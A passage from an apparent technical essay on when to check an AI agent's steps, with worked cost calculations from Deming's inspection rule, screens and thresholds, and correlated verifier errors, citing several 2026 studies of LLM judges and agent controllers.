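Deming's rule allows for this. As SPC for Excel explains, "no inspection" still means inspecting enough material to know that the supplier's process remains in control. These checks may cost more than they save on the current run, but they make up for it by showing when the policy should change. Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm also makes such checks. Even when the weak verifier's score is decisive, it occasionally calls the strong verifier at random, because it can adjust its thresholds only on answers that the strong verifier has examined. A team that checks 5% of steps for this purpose should judge those checks by what it learns, since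 the errors they catch won't justify the checking if p is below p*.

Deming was also wary of treating the inputs as fixed. *Some Statistical Logic in the Management of Quality* (Deming, 1971) describes a calculation that put the best workload for an inspector at 60 items a day, too few to be practical. The company improved supervision and working conditions instead of hiring more inspectors, and a new calculation gave a workload three times as high. In the running example, checking every step lowers the cost of a run from 100 to 86.25, but halving the error rate to 1% would lower it to 50 with no checks at all. Whether improving the agent is the better investment depends on what the improvement costs.

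### What breaks the rule

The proof assumes that the total cost is the sum of the costs at each step, that errors are independent, and that nobody can tell the steps apart. If any of these assumptions fails, checking only some steps can minimize the total cost.

Costs are not additive when the price of a check depends on how many others there are. Suppose a reviewer charges 1 for each of the first 20 checks in a run and 1.5 for each one after that, which is overtime. A check in the example is not worthwhile at a price above 1.275, so the best policy is to check any 20 steps and stop. Equipment costs can also fail to be additive. Genov and colleagues recommend Deming's formula where the company can write off its equipment within the year and most of the cost varies with the number of parts. For an agent, the equivalent of expensive equipment might be a test environment that takes weeks to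 build.

The losses from separate errors may not be additive either. Deming calls the multiplicative effect of defects passed on from earlier operations "astounding", because one bad sub-assembly spoils the product however well everyone works afterwards. If only the first escaped error in a run does harm, checking nothing costs 64 on average and checking everything costs 84. The best policy is still one of the extremes, but it is now to check nothing instead of everything, because catching an error saves nothing if another one escapes.

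A reliability target can make it best to check only some of the steps, even when they all look alike. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) studies the cost of keeping a whole run's failure probability below a set limit. In one of its models, errors are independent, the verifier is perfect, and the agent retries each rejected step until the verifier accepts it. With a 2% error rate and a 10% limit, an operator could leave five of the 50 steps unverified, which gives a failure probability of 9.6%, but leaving six unverified would exceed the limit. If verification is the only other expense, the cheapest policy is therefore to verify 45 steps. The paper also considers a verifier that examines several steps at once, which again makes the cost of checking one step depend on the others.

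If errors are dependent, a few early checks can show whether more are worthwhile. Baudin observes that parts tumbled together in a supplier's box have lost the order in which the supplier made them, whereas parts on a factory's own line are still in order, and that order is informative. If the first and last pieces of a production run are good, the ones in between probably are too. An agent's log keeps its steps in order, so it is more like the factory's line than the box.

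Steps can also differ in ways that are visible before anyone checks them. Suppose that 90% of runs have an error rate of 1% and the other 10% have a rate of 11%, perhaps because they use an unfamiliar programming language. The overall rate is still 2%, and checking every step of every run still costs 86.25 on average. But each check adds a net 0.49 to the average cost in the easier runs and saves a net 7.14 in the harder ones. Checking every step of only the harder runs lowers the average cost to 64.3, with a tenth as many checks. This saving depends on someone recognising the harder runs in advance; otherwise, the differences between runs don't help in choosing where to make the first check.

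## If a screen can tell steps apart, find when selective checking wins

Recognising the harder runs in advance saved money because it directed checks to the runs with more errors. A screen does the same for individual steps, though imperfectly. In the running example, it flags 70% of the wrong steps (h) and 10% of the correct ones (g), and it costs 0.05 per step (k). An operator can now check nothing, check everything, or check only the flagged steps.

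### Comparing the three policies

The value of a check splits into two parts, according to whether the step is wrong or correct. Checking a wrong step gains

B = s·(L − r) − c = 0.8 × 95 − 1 = 75.

Checking a correct step can only lose, and on average it loses

D = c + f·a = 1 + 0.05 × 5 = 1.25.

Compared with leaving steps unchecked, the policies are therefore worth, per step:

checking every step: p·B − (1 − p)·D = 1.5 − 1.225 = 0.275

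checking flagged steps: h·p·B − g·(1 − p)·D − k = 1.05 − 0.1225 − 0.05 = 0.8775

The value of checking every step is again V. Relying on the screen gives up 30% of the gain from wrong steps, which is 0.45, but avoids 90% of the loss on correct ones, which is 1.10.

| Expected cost per run | Check none | Check all | Check flagged steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Checks | 0 | 50 | 5.6 |
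| Repairs | 0 | 4 | 2.8 |
| False alarms | 0 | 12.25 | 1.2 |
| Undetected errors | 100 | 20 | 44 |
| **Total** | 100 | 86.25 | 56.1 |

Selective checking lets through more than twice as many errors as full checking but costs a third less. The calculation assumes that the check catches errors the screen flags as reliably as it catches other errors. That assumption fails if the screen and the check tend to miss the same errors.

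### The range in which selective checking wins

Selective checking beats no checking only if the flagged steps are worth a check. It beats full checking only if the unflagged steps are not. With a free screen, both conditions hold exactly when

(1 − h)/(1 − g) < (1 − p)·D / (p·B) < h/g.

The ratio in the middle is the loss from full checking on correct steps divided by the gain on wrong ones. In the example, it is 1.225/1.5, or about 0.82.

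The upper bound, h/g, is 7, because the screen is seven times as likely to flag a wrong step as a correct one. Flagged steps are therefore worth checking even if the loss from checking over the whole run is up to seven times the gain. The lower bound is one third, because the screen does not flag 30% of the wrong steps and 90% of the correct ones. Unflagged steps are worth skipping as long as the loss over the whole run is more than a third of the gain.

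In medicine, these two ratios are called a test's positive and negative likelihood ratios. De Rooij and colleagues explain that weighting the benefits and harms of treatment by these ratios turns a single treatment threshold into Pauker and Kassirer's two testing thresholds.

The same conditions can be expressed as probabilities. A flag raises the chance that a step is wrong from 2% to 12.5%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to 0.68%. The break-even error rate p* is 1.64%, which lies between the rates for unflagged and flagged steps. If both rates were on the same side of p*, a flag couldn't change whether to check a step, and the screen would be worth nothing.

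If the screen has a cost k, selective checking beats no checking only when k is less than h·p·B − g·(1 − p)·D, and beats full checking only when k is less than (1 − g)·(1 − p)·D − (1 − h)·p·B. These limits are 0.93 and 0.65 in the example, so the screen could cost thirteen times as much as it does before full checking became better.

### What happens as the stakes rise

The example has one error per run on average, so the totals are L with no checks, 66.25 + 0.2L with full checking, and about 12.1 + 0.44L with selective checking.

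| Escape cost (L) | Check none | Check all | Check flagged steps | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 68.25 | 16.5 | None |
| 100 | 100 | 86.25 | 56.1 | Flagged steps |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 266.25 | 452.1 | All |

Checking no steps costs least when L is below about 22, selective checking costs least from there to about 226, and checking every step costs least above that. Selective checking saves the most, 34 per run, at L = 82.8, where checking every step and checking none cost the same. A team that can't decide between those two policies therefore has the most to gain from a screen.

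In this model, high stakes favor checking more steps over choosing which steps to check. At L = 1,000, selective checking saves about 53 per run on checks and false alarms, net of the screen. But it also skips 0.3 wrong steps per run, and checking those would have saved about 239.

The error rate has a similar effect. With L back at 100, selective checking is cheapest for error rates between about 0.33% and 4.5%.

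### Where to set the screen's threshold

Most screens produce a score, and the operator has to choose the threshold above which a step is flagged. If the score is a calibrated error probability, q, checking the step is worth q·B − (1 − q)·D. This is positive when q exceeds p*, so the threshold should be p*. The cost of the screen doesn't affect the threshold, because the operator has already incurred it by the time the score is known.

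If a review prevents the whole loss, the threshold is again Deming's ratio, the cost of a review divided by the loss it prevents. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies this ratio to single AI answers. An answer with a 30% chance of a fault goes to review if the ratio is 20%, but not if it is 40%.

Suppose the screen in the running example sorts steps into five bands and flags those in the top two. Together, these two bands contain 70% of the wrong steps and 10% of the correct ones.

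| Band | Share of wrong steps | Share of correct steps | Steps per run | Error probability | Worth checking if L exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 40% | 2% | 1.4 | 29% | 10 |
| High | 30% | 8% | 4.2 | 7.1% | 27 |
| Middle | 15% | 20% | 10.0 | 1.5% | 108 |
| Low | 10% | 30% | 14.8 | 0.68% | 236 |
| Bottom | 5% | 40% | 19.7 | 0.25% | 619 |

At L = 100, the rule is to check only the top two bands, because the middle band's 1.5% is just below p*. Wrongly checking the middle band too would add only 1 to the cost of a run, whereas leaving out the high band would add 17.6. Errors in the score raise the cost only if they put a step on the wrong side of p*, and they raise it more the further the step's true probability is from p*.

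The threshold for flagging a step should fall as the stakes, L, rise. At L = 300, checking everything costs 126 per run. Flagging the top two bands costs 144, but flagging the top four costs 116. If the operator resets the threshold for each L, selective checking is cheapest for L from about 18 to 556, compared with 22 to 226 for a fixed threshold.

#### The same rule on an ROC curve

Engineers and doctors often choose a threshold from a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the hit rate h (vertical axis) against the false-flag rate g (horizontal axis) for every possible threshold. The bottom left corner represents a threshold that flags nothing, which means checking no steps, and the top right represents one that flags everything, which means checking every step. If a screen can't tell wrong steps from correct ones, its curve runs along the diagonal between these corners.

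Adding a band to the flag moves the point up by the band's share of wrong steps and to the right by its share of correct ones. For the five bands, from top to bottom, the slopes of these moves are 20, 3.75, 0.75, 0.33 and 0.125. A move is worthwhile if its slope is greater than (1 − p)·D / (p·B), which is 0.82, so the operator should stop after two bands. This is the same answer as before because, as Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, show for medical predictions, the best point on the curve is where its slope equals

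(1 − p)/p × p*/(1 − p*).

They also show the danger of choosing a threshold for accuracy alone. A popular method maximises the Youden index, h − g, which ignores costs. They used six patient characteristics to predict death from coronary heart disease within 30 years for 4,658 people, 30% of whom died of it. The Youden threshold was 30.6%. For a doctor whose own costs justified treatment at a much lower or higher probability, using the Youden threshold was worse than treating everyone or no one. In the five-band example, the Youden index always selects the top two bands, so it does worse than full checking at L = 300.

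#### Keep the costs out of the score

When a language model produces the score, an operator might state in its prompt how serious each kind of mistake is and ask for a decision. Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, tested this with four AI code reviewers and 720 patches, half of which failed their tests. One prompt weighted both kinds of mistake equally, while another weighted accepting a bad patch ten times as heavily as rejecting a good one and gave the resulting threshold of 9.1%. The evidence was the same under both prompts, so the reported probability of failure should not have changed, but it moved by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average.

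Much of that movement is ordinary variation between runs, since repeating an unchanged prompt also moved the figure. The costs added only 2 to 7 points beyond that, and the addition was not clearly above zero for one reviewer. The effect on decisions was larger. Kudum and colleagues applied the same 9.1% threshold in code to both sets of probabilities. The loss per pair of patches was between 1.24 and 3.53 with probabilities from the high-cost prompt, and between 1.00 and 1.13 with those from the equal-cost prompt. One reviewer had often copied the printed threshold as its estimate. It is safer to ask for the probability first and apply the costs in code.

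#### A second threshold

Kiyani and colleagues prove that when the operator can also reject a step without checking it, the best policy needs at most two thresholds on a calibrated score. In the running example, the upper threshold is 15.8%, and steps in the top band are wrong 29% of the time. Reworking those steps without a check would save a further 4.3 per run, if that rework is as reliable as rework after a check. A score is most useful if it often falls near 0 or 1, which Kiyani and colleagues call sharpness, because few steps then need a check.

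### How a weak or costly screen closes the range

As a screen gets worse, h approaches g and both bounds approach 1. Once the bounds meet, selective checking is never the best policy, whatever the costs and error rates. If using the screen has a cost, the bounds meet before h reaches g. The next table varies the screen and keeps the example's other values.

| Hit rate (h) | False-flag rate (g) | Screen cost (k) | Selective checking is cheapest for L between |
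|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 0.05 | 18 and 1,322 |
| 70% | 10% | 0.05 | 22 and 226 |
| 70% | 10% | 0.5 | 62 and 132 |
| 40% | 20% | 0.05 | 52 and 103 |
| 40% | 30% | 0.05 | 71 and 90 |
| 40% | 20% | 0.25 | never |

A higher hit rate mainly raises the upper limit on the stakes at which selective checking wins, because the errors that the screen misses cause large losses when stakes are high.

One inequality shows whether the range exists at all:

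k < (h − g)·(1 − p)·D.

It follows from a result by Böttcher and Felder on medical tests. A test is worth most when the doctor would otherwise be indifferent between treating and not treating, and its value there is an amount proportional to the Youden index, minus the cost of the test. For the example's screen, the right-hand side is 0.735. The Youden index is therefore a good guide to whether a screen could ever be worth using, though a poor guide to the threshold.

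Drummond and Holte (2005), in *Cost Curves*, call this range the "operating range" of a classifier, a program that sorts cases into two classes. Outside it, putting every case in the same class costs less. They point out that accuracy figures and ROC curves make this easy to overlook. To illustrate, they approximately reproduced earlier experiments on sonar data that had compared ways of training classifiers at four cost ratios, up to 10 to 1. The ratios of 5 to 1 and 10 to 1 fell outside the operating ranges, so all the classifiers compared at those ratios were worse than putting every case in the same class.

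The code reviewers tested by Kudum and colleagues had the same limit. When accepting a bad patch and rejecting a good one were weighted equally, combining the reviewers' scores with a separate model's gave a loss of 0.69 to 0.85 per pair of patches, compared with 1 for accepting or rejecting everything. When accepting a bad patch was weighted ten times as heavily, the best use of those scores was to reject every patch. The scores were just as accurate, but almost none was low enough to justify accepting a patch.

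### Screening and review in Jev-LiteMAS

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) apply this arrangement to a team of AI agents in *Jev-LiteMAS*. They found that in three existing systems, choosing which agent works next and reviewing its output accounted for 32% to 44% of the text that the main language models processed. In their own system, Jev, a small model that can only choose between options, checks each piece of work first. If Jev passes it, the work goes ahead. Otherwise a full language model reviews the work and either accepts it or writes instructions for a repair.

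In the present notation, their formula for the expected cost of review per step is

k + [h·p + g·(1 − p)]·c.

The term in brackets is the share of steps that the screen sends on, 11.2% in the running example. The cost is 0.162 per step, or 8.1 per run, compared with 50 for reviewing every step. By this measure, a screen saves money if k is less than the cost of the reviews it avoids, here 0.888.

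The formula prices only the reviewing. It gives the same 8.1 against 50 when L is 1,000, although selective checking then costs 186 more per run than full checking. Taken alone it would also favour never reviewing anything. Wang, Lou and colleagues therefore calculate separately the chance that a step is wrong and the screen passes it, p·(1 − h), and say that designers should weigh it alongside the savings. The comparison with full checking needs two more terms: the false alarms that selective checking avoids, and the errors that it no longer catches. With both included, the most that the screen can cost is

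0.888 + (1 − g)·(1 − p)·f·a − (1 − h)·p·s·(L − r) = 0.888 + 0.2205 − 0.456 ≈ 0.65,

which matches the earlier limit. At L = 1,000 the result is negative, so even a free screen would not make selective checking cheaper than full checking.

Wang, Lou and colleagues measured how well Jev screens by inserting errors into the agents' work on 150 programming problems. They compared Jev with Qwen3-1.7B, a small general-purpose language model. The last two columns below show the running example with the measured rates, with k still at 0.05.

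| Screen | Hit rate (h) | False-flag rate (g) | Cost per run at L = 100 | Selective checking is cheapest for L between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 91.3% | 6.7% | 38.1 | 15 and 795 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 44.7% | 0.7% | 69.4 | 14 and 138 |

Qwen3-1.7B flagged only one correct solution in 150, compared with ten for Jev, but Qwen3-1.7B missed more than half of the errors. The line joining the two screens on an ROC curve has a slope of 7.8. Drummond and Holte show that this slope determines the misclassification costs at which two classifiers perform equally well. Qwen3-1.7B is the better screen only when L is below about 16, and checking is barely worthwhile at those values.

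These hit rates may be too high, since inserted errors could be easier to spot than an agent's own. Wang, Lou and colleagues also warn that p has to be estimated from ordinary runs, because the proportion of errors in such an experiment doesn't measure it.

### When some errors cost more than others

So far every escaped error has cost the same. In practice a run mixes steps that hardly matter, such as a search, with a few that matter a lot, such as a payment. Suppose 45 of the 50 steps have an escape cost of 10 and the other five have an escape cost of 910. The average is still 100 and every step has the same 2% chance of being wrong, so checking none still costs 100 and checking all still costs 86.25.

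The screen described above still gives a cost of 56.1, because it detects only signs of error. Checking the five important steps in every run, whatever their scores, lowers the cost to 33.8 with slightly fewer checks. No threshold on the score would lower it further, because in the five-band table an escape cost of 910 justifies checking every band and one of 10 justifies checking none.

If both the error probability q and the escape cost L vary between steps, the operator should check a step when

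q·s·(L − r) > c + (1 − q)·f·a.

The left side depends on the product of probability and loss, so uncertainty alone can point to the wrong steps. An uncertainty score would rank a search with a 10% chance of error above a transfer with a 1% chance. But if the escape cost is 10 for the search and 1,000 for the transfer, checking the search would lose 0.83, while checking the transfer would gain 6.7.

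*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a similar rule for software that reads invoices and other financial documents. A person should review a field when its error probability exceeds c/L plus the probability that the field is still wrong after review. A single confidence threshold for all fields is therefore not generally best.

This version of the rule also sets a minimum error probability below which checking does harm. If reviewers leave 0.5% of fields wrong regardless of the fields' initial quality, reviewing a field with a 0.3% chance of error makes an error more likely, no matter how large L is. The running example has no such minimum because it assumes that needless rework never damages a correct step. If one needless rework in twenty damaged a correct step, checking steps with an error probability below about 0.31% would do harm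 even at extremely high stakes.

*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulated the effect of unequal stakes on agents that call outside tools. Its controller uses facts available before a call to estimate how much harm the call could do, such as whether the tool can change data or move money, and how many records or how much money the call involves. Each simulated run had 20 actions. Of the actions, 58% only read information, 28% were reversible and 14% were irreversible. The controller could have an action verified, try it in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the environment), or ask a person to approve it. The table compares three ways of choosing which actions to examine, all using the same amount of computation.

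| Actions ranked by | Runs with a seriously harmful error | Average harm per run | Runs with no error | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error probability | 14.8% | 0.184 | 48.8% | 6.9% |
| Size of possible harm | 4.4% | 0.136 | 43.5% | 13.8% |
| Probability × harm | 5.8% | 0.120 | 46.3% | 12.6% |

Ranking by the product gave the lowest average harm, as the rule predicts. Ranking by error probability gave the most runs without errors, because counting error-free runs treats a failed search the same as a failed transfer. A team that judges its policy by task success could therefore choose the ranking that leads to the most harm.

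Part of the improvement came from using stronger checks on the actions that mattered most. Zhang and colleagues assumed, without measuring, that human approval removes 96% of errors and verification only 58%. When verification was the only check available, ranking actions by possible harm instead of error probability reduced the share of seriously harmful runs only from 19.3% to 15.5%. Because the results depend on these assumptions, the simulation is stronger evidence for the order of the ranking methods than for the size of the differences between them.

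## Allow for errors that are correlated

The cost comparisons so far assume that steps go wrong independently and that a check catches every kind of error equally often. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true of an agent. If it misreads an instruction, every later step that relies on that instruction may be wrong for the same reason. An error plausible enough to escape the screen may also escape the check, and a second check by the same model may repeat the first one's mistake. Checking a few steps is useful when errors share a cause, because the results can show whether other steps are likely to be wrong, but further checks are less useful if they tend to miss the same errors.

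### When a sample says nothing about the rest

In 1943 the statistician Alexander Mood worked out when an inspector can learn about the rest of a batch from a sample. The inspector learns nothing if the process makes each item defective independently and with the same known probability, p. Barnett (1991), in *The Validity of Sampling Theory*, retraces the derivation. The batch is a random draw from the process, so its number of defects follows the binomial distribution, like the number of sixes in a series of dice rolls. After averaging over all the batches that could have produced a given sample, Barnett finds that the number of defects among the remaining items is also binomial, with the same probability p however many defects the sample contained.

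Suppose a perfect check of ten of the 50 steps finds three errors. The expected number of errors in the whole run rises from 1 to 3 + 40 × 0.02 = 3.8. But the expected number in the other 40 steps is still 0.8, the same as if the first ten had all been correct.

According to Barnett, Mood concluded only that it makes no sense to use the number of defects in a sample to decide whether to inspect the rest of the batch. Barnett was replying to an article that took Mood's conclusion to mean that a sample contains no information about the batch. A sample does contain some, but only because it is part of the batch. Case and Keats later compared five assumptions about how defects vary from batch to batch, and also found sampling useless under the binomial assumption.

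Errors are no longer independent if the team already knows how many there are. If it knows that exactly one of 50 steps is wrong and finds that error in the first ten, the other 40 must be correct, so it has reason to stop checking. If the first ten are all correct, the chance that each remaining step is wrong rises from 2% to 2.5%.

### When some runs are much worse than others

Hald (1978), in *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by Attributes*, reports that in his experience the error rate normally varies from batch to batch. Sooner or later the process also goes out of control and produces much worse batches until somebody notices.

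A whole agent run can go wrong in a similar way. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) examined agents that search for information and write up an answer. Misread constraints and anchoring (sticking to an early idea) were less common than other errors, but runs that contained them were more likely to fail. This is consistent with one mistake spoiling many steps, although a single fatal step would produce the same pattern.

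Suppose the agent misunderstands its task in 10% of runs, and 18.2% of the steps in those runs are wrong, compared with 0.2% in the others. The overall error rate is still 2%, so checking every step gains the same 13.75 per run over checking nothing. But once one step is found to be wrong, the chance that any other step in the same run is wrong rises from 2% to 16.6%.

A team could check the first five steps and continue only if the check rejects at least one of them. That happens in 64% of the bad runs and 23% of the good ones. Each further check gains 12.63 on average in a bad run and loses 1.10 in a good one, so the plan gains

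5 × 0.275 + 45 × (0.1 × 0.644 × 12.63 − 0.9 × 0.232 × 1.10) ≈ 27.6

per run. This is twice the gain from checking every step, with 17 checks on average instead of 50. If the check rejects any of the first five steps, the expected error rate of the other 45 rises to 4.4%, and if it rejects none, the rate falls to 1.1%. The break-even rate of 1.64% lies between these figures, so the sample changes what the team should do next. With independent errors, the rate would be 2% in both cases.

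Most of the rejections are still false alarms, and only 24% of the runs that trigger further checks are bad. But the rework after a rejection usually shows whether the step was wrong. If the team waits for that result and checks further only after a confirmed error, 88% of the runs it checks further are bad. The table compares the two rules, with checking nothing as the baseline.

| Steps checked first | Gain if any rejection triggers the rest | Gain if only a confirmed error does |
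|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.3 | 9.2 |
| 5 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| 9 | 30.8 | 41.1 |
| 13 | 28.9 | 43.5 |
| 20 | 23.4 | 40.8 |
| 50 (all) | 13.75 | 13.75 |

Knowing in advance which runs were bad would be worth 63.1, and the best plan in the table obtains more than two thirds of that. The exact sample size matters little. For one common type of inspection plan and large batches, Hald calculates that a sample between half and twice the best size raises the avoidable cost by at most about 14%. He considers choosing the right model more important than knowing its parameters precisely.

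The difference between runs matters more. In the earlier example of easier and harder runs, with error rates of 1% and 11%, checking five steps and continuing to check if any is rejected gains only 12.7, less than checking everything. Checking ten steps first gains 16.6. For batches that come from either a better or a worse process, *Single Sampling Inspection Plans with Specified Acceptance Probability and Minimum Average Costs* gives the condition that the break-even rate must lie between the two error rates. If the easier runs had an error rate of 2%, every step would be worth checking, whatever the results of the first five.

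These gains also depend on the checker's mistakes being independent from one step to the next. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) tested a verifier on groups of eight answers that a small language model gave to the same math question. Within each group, the verifier's errors had a correlation of 0.53. The correlation was close to zero where the verifier only had to ignore differences in formatting, and highest where it had to interpret the structure of an answer, such as a fraction or a square root. A checker that misinterprets the notation in one run could likewise reject several correct steps and trigger an unnecessary full check. Waiting for a confirmed error before starting a full check guards against this.

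It also matters which part of the run the sample comes from. In the runs that *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* examined, agents tended to search among the wrong candidates during retrieval, but mostly mishandled evidence while verifying and finishing their answers. Five correct steps at the start may therefore be little evidence that the later steps are correct. A team can spread its sample over the whole run if it checks after the run finishes, but not if it has to intervene while the agent is working.

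### Errors that both the screen and the check miss

An error that the screen misses may also be hard for the check to detect. This doesn't affect selective checking, which applies the check only to steps that the screen flags. Full checking also applies it to the steps that the screen passes, so its results depend on how well the check works on those steps.

On average, a run contains 0.3 wrong steps and 44.1 correct ones that the screen does not flag. Checking them all takes 44.4 checks and adds 11.0 in false alarms, although full checking saves the 2.5 spent on the screen. If the check catches a share s₀ of the unflagged errors, full checking is cheaper than selective checking only when

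0.3 × s₀ × (L − 5) > 52.9, or L > 5 + 176.4/s₀.

With s₀ = 0.8, this gives the limit of about 226 found earlier. With s₀ = 0.3, the limit rises to about 593.

To express such shared misses as a correlation, the table uses a formula from Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. If two examiners miss shares m₁ and m₂ of all errors, and their misses have correlation ρ, the share that both miss is

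m₁·m₂ + ρ·√(m₁(1 − m₁)·m₂(1 − m₂)).

The part before the plus sign is what two independent examiners would both miss, and the rest is the overlap due to correlation. In the table, the catch rate on flagged errors stays at 0.8.

| Catch rate on unflagged errors (s₀) | Correlation of misses (ρ) | Errors in 100 that escape full checking | Full checking is cheaper for L above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 20 | 226 |
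| 0.5 | 0.30 | 29 | 358 |
| 0.3 | 0.48 | 35 | 593 |
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 41 | 1,769 |

Selective checking misses 44 errors in 100 in every row. The range over which it beats full checking widens only because full checking gets worse, and the unflagged steps are no safer. At L = 500, a team that assumed s₀ = 0.8 would expect full checking to cost 166 per run. If s₀ is really 0.3, full checking costs 240.5, slightly more than the 232 for selective checking. Selective checking is still a poor policy in that case, because losses from undetected errors make up 220 of the 232.

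The better response is to find another check for the unflagged steps. At L = 500, a check that caught 80% of their errors would be worth using at any price up to 2.4. The existing check catches 30% of them and is worth 0.76 per step, less than its price of 1.

Asking the same model a different question is sometimes enough to catch errors it would otherwise miss. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested how well people and language models spot flaws in written chains of reasoning. Both found missing premises harder to spot than contradictions or fabrications. The models detected 31% of these omissions with a generic prompt and 79% with a prompt that listed the types of error to look for, with a false-positive rate of 20% in both cases. A prompt aimed specifically at omissions raised detection to 90%, but the false-positive rate rose to 50%. If 2% of steps contained an omission and each false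 alarm meant a loss of 5, switching from the list prompt to the omission-specific one would be worthwhile only for L above about 673.

### Running the same check again

A team might instead run the existing check several times. Suppose that a share u of errors is invisible to the checker, which misses them every time, and that it catches each of the others with probability s on every attempt. The share of errors that escape t checks is then

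u + (1 − u)(1 − s)^t.

If u is zero, the misses are independent and this share shrinks towards zero. Otherwise it never falls below u. In the next table, s varies so that a single check always misses 20% of all errors.

| Invisible errors (u) | Missed by one check | Missed by two | Missed by three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 4.0% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 20% | 7.4% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 20% | 11.1% | 10.1% |
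| 15% | 20% | 15.3% | 15.0% |

A single check can't distinguish between these cases, but two can. If the checker misses a share m of known errors on one attempt and a share j on both, the formula gives

u = (j − m²)/(1 + j − 2m).

A checker that misses 20 of 100 errors on the first check and 11 of those 20 again on the second therefore has a u of about 10%. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) also recommends measuring the correlation with two repeats. If the correlation is low, more checks are a cheap way to gain reliability, but if it is high, the money is better spent on a different model, a tool or another source of evidence. The known errors should be ones the agent itself made, because another system's errors may be easier or harder for the checker to spot.

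Even a small share of invisible errors can remove most of the benefit of repeating a check. In the earlier example with L = 10,000, where declining meant a loss of 20, two independent checks saved 7.8 compared with declining at once. If 5% of errors are invisible to the checker, the same two checks save only 1.0. At 10%, a step that passes both checks still has an expected loss of 25, so the agent should decline and the checks are worth nothing. Repeating the check more times doesn't bring the expected loss below 20.

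Taking a majority vote over repeated checks can catch fewer errors than a single check. On errors that a checker catches 30% of the time, the majority of three attempts catches only 21.6%, because most attempts miss them. Voting helps when the checker is usually right, raising a catch rate of 80% to 89.6%. The same logic underlies Condorcet's jury theorem, in which a larger jury is more reliable only if its members are more likely to be right than wrong. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) extends the theorem to correlated calls to a verifier and derives a condition under which more calls stop helping.

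Averaging scores has a similar limit. *FUSE* (2026) points out that the average of many scores from one verifier approaches that verifier's long-run average for the answer. Averaging therefore removes random variation but not consistent mistakes, which helps explain an earlier finding that five samples from a strong verifier typically do no better than one. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found that the findings of reviews by the same model overlapped by 52.2%, so a repeat still turns up new findings, though some may be false alarms.

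### How often language models make the same mistakes

If repeated runs of one model miss the same errors, the obvious alternative is to use another model. This helps less the more the two models' errors coincide, and in most measurements they coincide far more than chance would predict.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, each question had three wrong options, so two models that were both wrong would choose the same option a third of the time by chance. They did so about 60% of the time, according to *When Does a Second Model Help?*. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer, and it reached 97% for two closely related Llama models. More accurate models also agreed more when they were wrong, so switching to better models doesn't by itself make errors more diverse.

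Adding many models runs into the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine language models judging the same items. A standard formula converts k correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

k / (1 + (k − 1)·ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18.

With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than 2.6 independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

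A panel can even do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. But the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so a shared wrong answer could win the vote.

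Other evidence suggests that different models often make different errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested how three strong models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, judged agents' work against lists of requirements. On average, their sets of errors overlapped by only 16.1% for research tasks and 20.6% for coding tasks. The models also differed in the kinds of errors they made. GPT-5.4, for example, tended to treat optional conditions in coding tasks as requirements.

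This is closer to checking an agent's steps than a multiple-choice exam is, so it deserves some weight. But a low overlap doesn't prove independence. If overlap means the share of cases with at least one wrong judge in which both are wrong, two independent judges that each err 20% of the time would overlap by 11%, and two that each err 30% of the time by 18%. Whether 20.6% is high or low therefore depends on how often the judges err.

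#### Choosing a second checker

People often recommend taking the second checker from a different model family. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open-weight models from five families, all judging whether the same fixed claims were true. The researchers used simple classifiers called probes to read each model's verdicts from its internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a team learns more by testing a particular pair than by knowing the models' families.

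In the running example, accuracy can matter more than low correlation. If two checks each miss 20% of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.36, 9.8% of errors get past both. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but using a second check that misses 10% of errors reduces it to 6.3%. A less accurate checker from another family could therefore leave more errors undetected than a more accurate one from the same family.

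Contradictions can expose some of the errors that two models share, which agreement between the models doesn't reveal. Gorbett and colleagues asked models separately whether sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and whether it is larger. If two models accept both statements, they share an error, and we can tell without knowing the right answer. On three of the datasets, typically between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, while contradictions could prove only 2% to 11% false. The test misses the shared error when both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent.

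*Grading the Graders* (2026) similarly concludes that a single verifier can't detect its own blind spots, and that more data or denser sampling doesn't remove them. When someone can write the requirement down precisely, it recommends a formal check instead of a model's judgement.

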